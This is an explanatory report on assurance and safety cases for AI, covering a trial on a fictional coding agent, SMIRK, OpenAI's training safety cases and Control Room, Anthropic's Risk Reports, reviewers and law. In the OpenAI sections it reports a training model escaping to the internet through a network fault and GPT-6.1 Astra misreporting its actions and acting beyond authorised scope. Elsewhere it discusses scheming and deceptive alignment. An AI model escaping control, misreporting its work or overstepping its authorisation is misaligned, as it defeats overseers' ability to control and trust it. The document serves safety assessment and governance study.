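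Two documents would record it. One is an "Understanding Basis", in which the case's writers add several analyses to an Assurance 2.0 case. They identify simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth for the decision, such as treating an AI agent as a human employee with the same access. They compare the case with knowledge from other fields and explain any surprises. They also look for signs that the case is coherent only because someone left out awkward facts.

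The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small assurance case whose top claim is that they understand enough to make this decision. The statement covers the system in its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how to revise it.

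Someone could ask the hospital's medical director, who chairs the board, to explain without notes why radiologists count as treating patients they have never met, or what happens to the case if the care-task data are a week late. They could also give her a plausible but faulty argument written by a language model and ask her to find the mistake.

The person making the decision doesn't have to understand the formal proof herself. She can rely on an expert's understanding if she knows what the proof contributes to the case and has good reasons to trust the expert. She must also list what she doesn't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. She may not need to know how the proof software works, but if she doesn't know what the proof assumes about the data, she has to find out, rely on someone who does and justify doing so, or postpone the decision.

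A team of four spent 12 weeks on a trial, with support from the research leader and the method's developer. In the main scenario, a fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The team focused on the risk that the agent would scheme, that is, covertly pursue its own aims.

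RobotCorp hoped to rely on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, but it didn't suit RobotCorp's needs. It covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. It also ruled out only "severe harm", which reviewers had taken to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

The team added controls on how the company checks code and how the robots respond to faults. It also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing those controls and gathering evidence for them. Barrett and colleagues consider this the main finding, because trying to justify its understanding led the team to improve the engineering. Team members also discovered gaps in their understanding when they wrote the personal statements, even though they had worked on the case.

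For the second scenario, Barrett and colleagues sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it the way RobotCorp can test a particular coding agent. The case would therefore have to cover a general class of systems and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. The team found that the same framework could still organise the argument and identify its less justified parts.

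The trial left the central question open. The team devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but never gave them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests would distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has memorised a good summary. RobotCorp's controls existed only on paper, and the team had no evidence about how well they worked. The case was also too immature for the team to analyse confidence or residual risk. Several serious defeaters were unresolved, including the concern that the agent might act faster than anyone could respond.

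The people running the trial had helped design the method, and without a comparison group they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the method rather than from 12 weeks of careful thought. A useful next trial would give several decision-makers the same case with a serious flaw in it, have only some of them complete the personal statement, and count how many in each group approve the system.

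## Assurance cases in use, and what reviewers have found

The invented hospital's patient-safety board has never judged an assurance case before, so it reads cases that other organisations have written. For each one, it asks what the top claim is, which policy the claim refers to, who defined the terms, what evidence supports the claim, and who reviewed it.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

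SMIRK is an experimental system, run only in a simulator, that automatically brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to give researchers a complete safety case to study, as they describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They released the software and the safety case under an open-source licence.

The top claim is that the machine-learning component for recognising pedestrians is safe enough within SMIRK's operational design domain, the driving conditions SMIRK is designed for. The team kept those conditions to a minimum, but the safety case was still large.

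The policy is SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), a car-industry standard that was still in development. It covers cars that work as designed but are still dangerous, for instance because the camera software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. An older standard covers parts that malfunction. Under SOTIF, testers first check the dangerous situations they know about, then search for ones they don't. SOTIF leaves out deliberate attacks, and so does the SMIRK case, so the case doesn't show what a doctored image would do to the brake.

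Borg and colleagues produced the evidence by following AMLAS, a method whose six stages produce 34 items. They believe they were the first to apply the whole method without having designed it. They tested both the detector and the complete braking system, SMIRK, using the simulator for the complete system, because testing a model alone misses many dangerous failures. SMIRK also checks for camera images unlike those in its training data.

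They report three lessons. The first is that a simulator limits what the "negative examples", images without a pedestrian, can establish. A simulated road contains only the objects somebody has modelled, while a real one has statues, posters and coats on hooks. SMIRK could therefore brake for no reason much more often on a real road than its tests suggest.

The team also found that measuring an object detector's performance is less intuitive than it looks, and that staff need training to do it. For example, someone has to decide how closely the box the detector draws must match the pedestrian to count as a detection.

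The last lesson is about choosing between trained models. The team wrote a formula, called a fitness function, that scores each candidate. In an invented example, model A misses 4% of pedestrians and brakes wrongly in 1% of empty scenes, while model B misses 2% and brakes wrongly in 5%. If both mistakes count equally, A has the better (lower) score, 5 against 7. If a missed pedestrian counts ten times as much, B has the better score, 25 against 41. The formula therefore depends on a judgement about how much unnecessary braking is acceptable to save a pedestrian. That judgement belongs in the adequacy argument, where people outside the programming team can dispute it.

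### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

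The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Their implied top claim is that it is safe to continue the training run, and most of them would support one of three lower claims.

| Claim | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Training doesn't teach the model to misbehave | Clean the training data, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and hide the model's reasoning from automated graders |
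| The model can't get out | Have partly trained models attack the sandbox, then close the gaps they find |
| Staff would notice and stop it | Monitor agents live, store their records where nobody can edit them, and pause a run automatically if a serious alert goes off |

Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and each could veto the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to care about it. However, all the reviewers work for the company that wants to build the model.

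The blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He objects, for example, to the definition of a misalignment incident, because he thinks an attempt should count even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. A company that counts only successful breaches could report a falling number of incidents while its models attempt them more often.

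On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to gain limited access to the internet, so the claim that the model can't get out failed in practice. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's aims, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it considers training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible practice. Later, when the model has more access, the argument for safety has to rely more on the model's own alignment.

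OpenAI has also connected the safety cases to Control Room, a system that controls research jobs' access to models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any job that runs models as agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room gives each job an ID and checks that it still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. Staff or monitoring software can withdraw permission, which stops the output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job stops.

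This prevents researchers from starting such a job without a case, but the link doesn't show that the case suits the job. A researcher could link a new experiment to a case approved for a different one.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. According to the explanation quoted by thezvi, the model was more deceptive, because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing tasks without permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

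A case for releasing an agent needs to establish that the agent reports its actions honestly and stays within its authorised scope. The tests contradicted both claims. Because both are necessary, strong results elsewhere couldn't have made up for this. The deception also weakens other evidence, because anyone relying on the model's account of its work has to check it independently.

The decision is encouraging, since a review that never stops anything is of little use. But Jain compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, which often attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulations, so being no worse is a low standard for staying within scope. Outsiders also can't tell from the comparison what score would have been good enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. It is therefore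 hard to tell how much the decision depended on a fixed safety requirement and how much on ordinary product judgement.

OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model with more reinforcement learning. A safety case for such a model would need evidence that the new training removes the faults, and that the model doesn't inherit them from the base model in a form that later tests could miss.

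### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Part of one of Anthropic's main safety documents looks a lot like an assurance case, although Anthropic doesn't call any of them that. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular Risk Reports and sets out what they should contain. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defines its terms and then argues from eight numbered claims. Claim 7 is that the "threat modeling is sufficient". This works as a side-claim, because the other claims support the conclusion only if Anthropic has considered the right threats.

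Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. Four arguments support it.

| Basis of the argument | Conclusion about unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
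| Anthropic's alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

The overall conclusion is stronger than any of its supports, which is reasonable only if they are fairly independent. Suppose "unlikely" means a doubt of 20% and "somewhat unlikely" a doubt of 40%. (Anthropic doesn't use these figures.) If the four arguments are independent reasons for the same conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies the doubts:

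0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.0064

That is a doubt of less than 1%, but it could be as high as 20% if one hidden fault would defeat all four arguments. A model's ability to recognise tests might be such a fault, since it could distort the alignment assessment and might also have distorted Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

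The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude, Anthropic's own model, may well find gaps, but it could share blind spots with the models under review.

A hospital that buys a model from Anthropic could accept all eight claims and still know very little about how safe the model would be on its own wards. The argument concerns catastrophic harm, which doesn't include privacy breaches such as showing a porter a neighbour's psychiatric notes.

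METR reviewed a separate section of the report, on the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A reviewer can accept that the risk is low and still dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold in the policy. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous Risk Report, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which version each used.

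It is less clear what would happen if Anthropic's argument failed. According to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version of the company's policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a firmer consequence for specified dangerous capabilities. OpenAI won't deploy a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to accept their safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

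### What outside reviewers may see and publish

The public can read Anthropic's report and METR's reviews, but not everything they rely on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument made sense, but not whether the results in it were right.

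OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inside of models during training.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests don't get models to do it, models haven't tried it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim depends on monitorability, which fell in GPT-6 Astra.

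| Review | What the reviewers can use | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment at Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on it |
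| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is sensible for readers, who at least learn where the gap is. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they don't have the same access as an employee, which Altman promised in September.

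Reviewers with more access tend to learn more that they can't publish. METR's work on automated research included an estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that "we redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder for others to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, whereas anyone who distrusts Borg and colleagues can examine SMIRK.

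### Do frontier safety cases depart from established practice?

Developers justify using safety cases for AI partly by pointing to the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that this record supports using them for AI only if the method stays recognisably the same. They think much of the research on frontier safety cases has left out the most important parts of the method.

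Their main objection is that research on frontier safety cases has concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model, where the argument is roughly that tests found nothing dangerous. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests on its engines are only one part of the argument for its safety. For a language model, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data.

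They also object to how researchers in this field choose hazards. One influential framework considers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard under that definition. In ordinary safety engineering, it is a hazard from the start. Engineers log it and eliminate it if they can, or reduce the risk if they can't. Under a British principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), they may stop when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Someone must then take responsibility for the remaining risk.

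This is good discipline for most harms but less helpful for human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that extinction seems to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate the assessment. They suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so even a negligible chance of extinction appears to dominate under ALARP too.

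Some of their criticisms concern how people write the arguments. One published example uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A test can directly support "the model failed these forty tasks", but concluding "no risk" from that result requires a further argument, which the example leaves out.

On the other side of the debate, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do so. It counts training and fine-tuning as development, so the proposal also covers unfinished models. AISI made safety cases a research programme in the same year. Its researchers have since sketched an argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks,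 and another that relies on controls around the model.

The method needs adapting because some of the old tools don't suit AI. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. A car maker can derive its requirements from established standards, but few equivalent standards exist for frontier AI. AISI's researchers list basic choices, such as what the top claim should be, as open problems.

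Feakins and colleagues offer their own outline in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two example hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure is better than a single round of tests, but it relies on much the same evidence, including the tests of deliberative alignment.

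Developers have since moved in the direction Feakins and colleagues wanted. OpenAI's September guidelines address training, the stage that Feakins and colleagues said others had neglected. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the next. For instance, if GPT-6.1 Astra's faults began in its base model, a case that started with reinforcement learning could describe the faults but couldn't explain how they arose.

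### What the law requires

British law requires safety cases from offshore operators, but the rules for frontier AI mostly require frameworks, reports or audits, none of which has to contain an argument that the system is safe enough. A framework describes how a developer intends to manage risk, a report records what the developer did and found, and an audit is a check by someone else.

| Rule or commitment | What it asks for |
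|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | A published framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A framework, and a report on each model that justifies accepting the remaining risk |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 | Independent assessments of safety controls |

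According to TensorFeed, California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code comes closest to requiring an assurance case, because its reports must give reasons. But it doesn't require developers to set out each step and side-claim, so a few confident paragraphs could look much like a careful argument.

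In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets both the Californian and the European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own practices, some of which go beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI uses "systemic" risks to mean both catastrophic risks under the Californian act and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Because the word now has two legal definitions, anyone who cites the framework in an assurance case should specify which one a claim uses.

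The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's safety cases for training therefore mostly cover a period that the framework doesn't.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a stronger duty. Shared industry standards would require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the requirement or what governments would do.

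It also needs a definition of the levels. OpenAI suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify. If that remained true, a company could be the only one to know whether it had reached a level that required a safety case.
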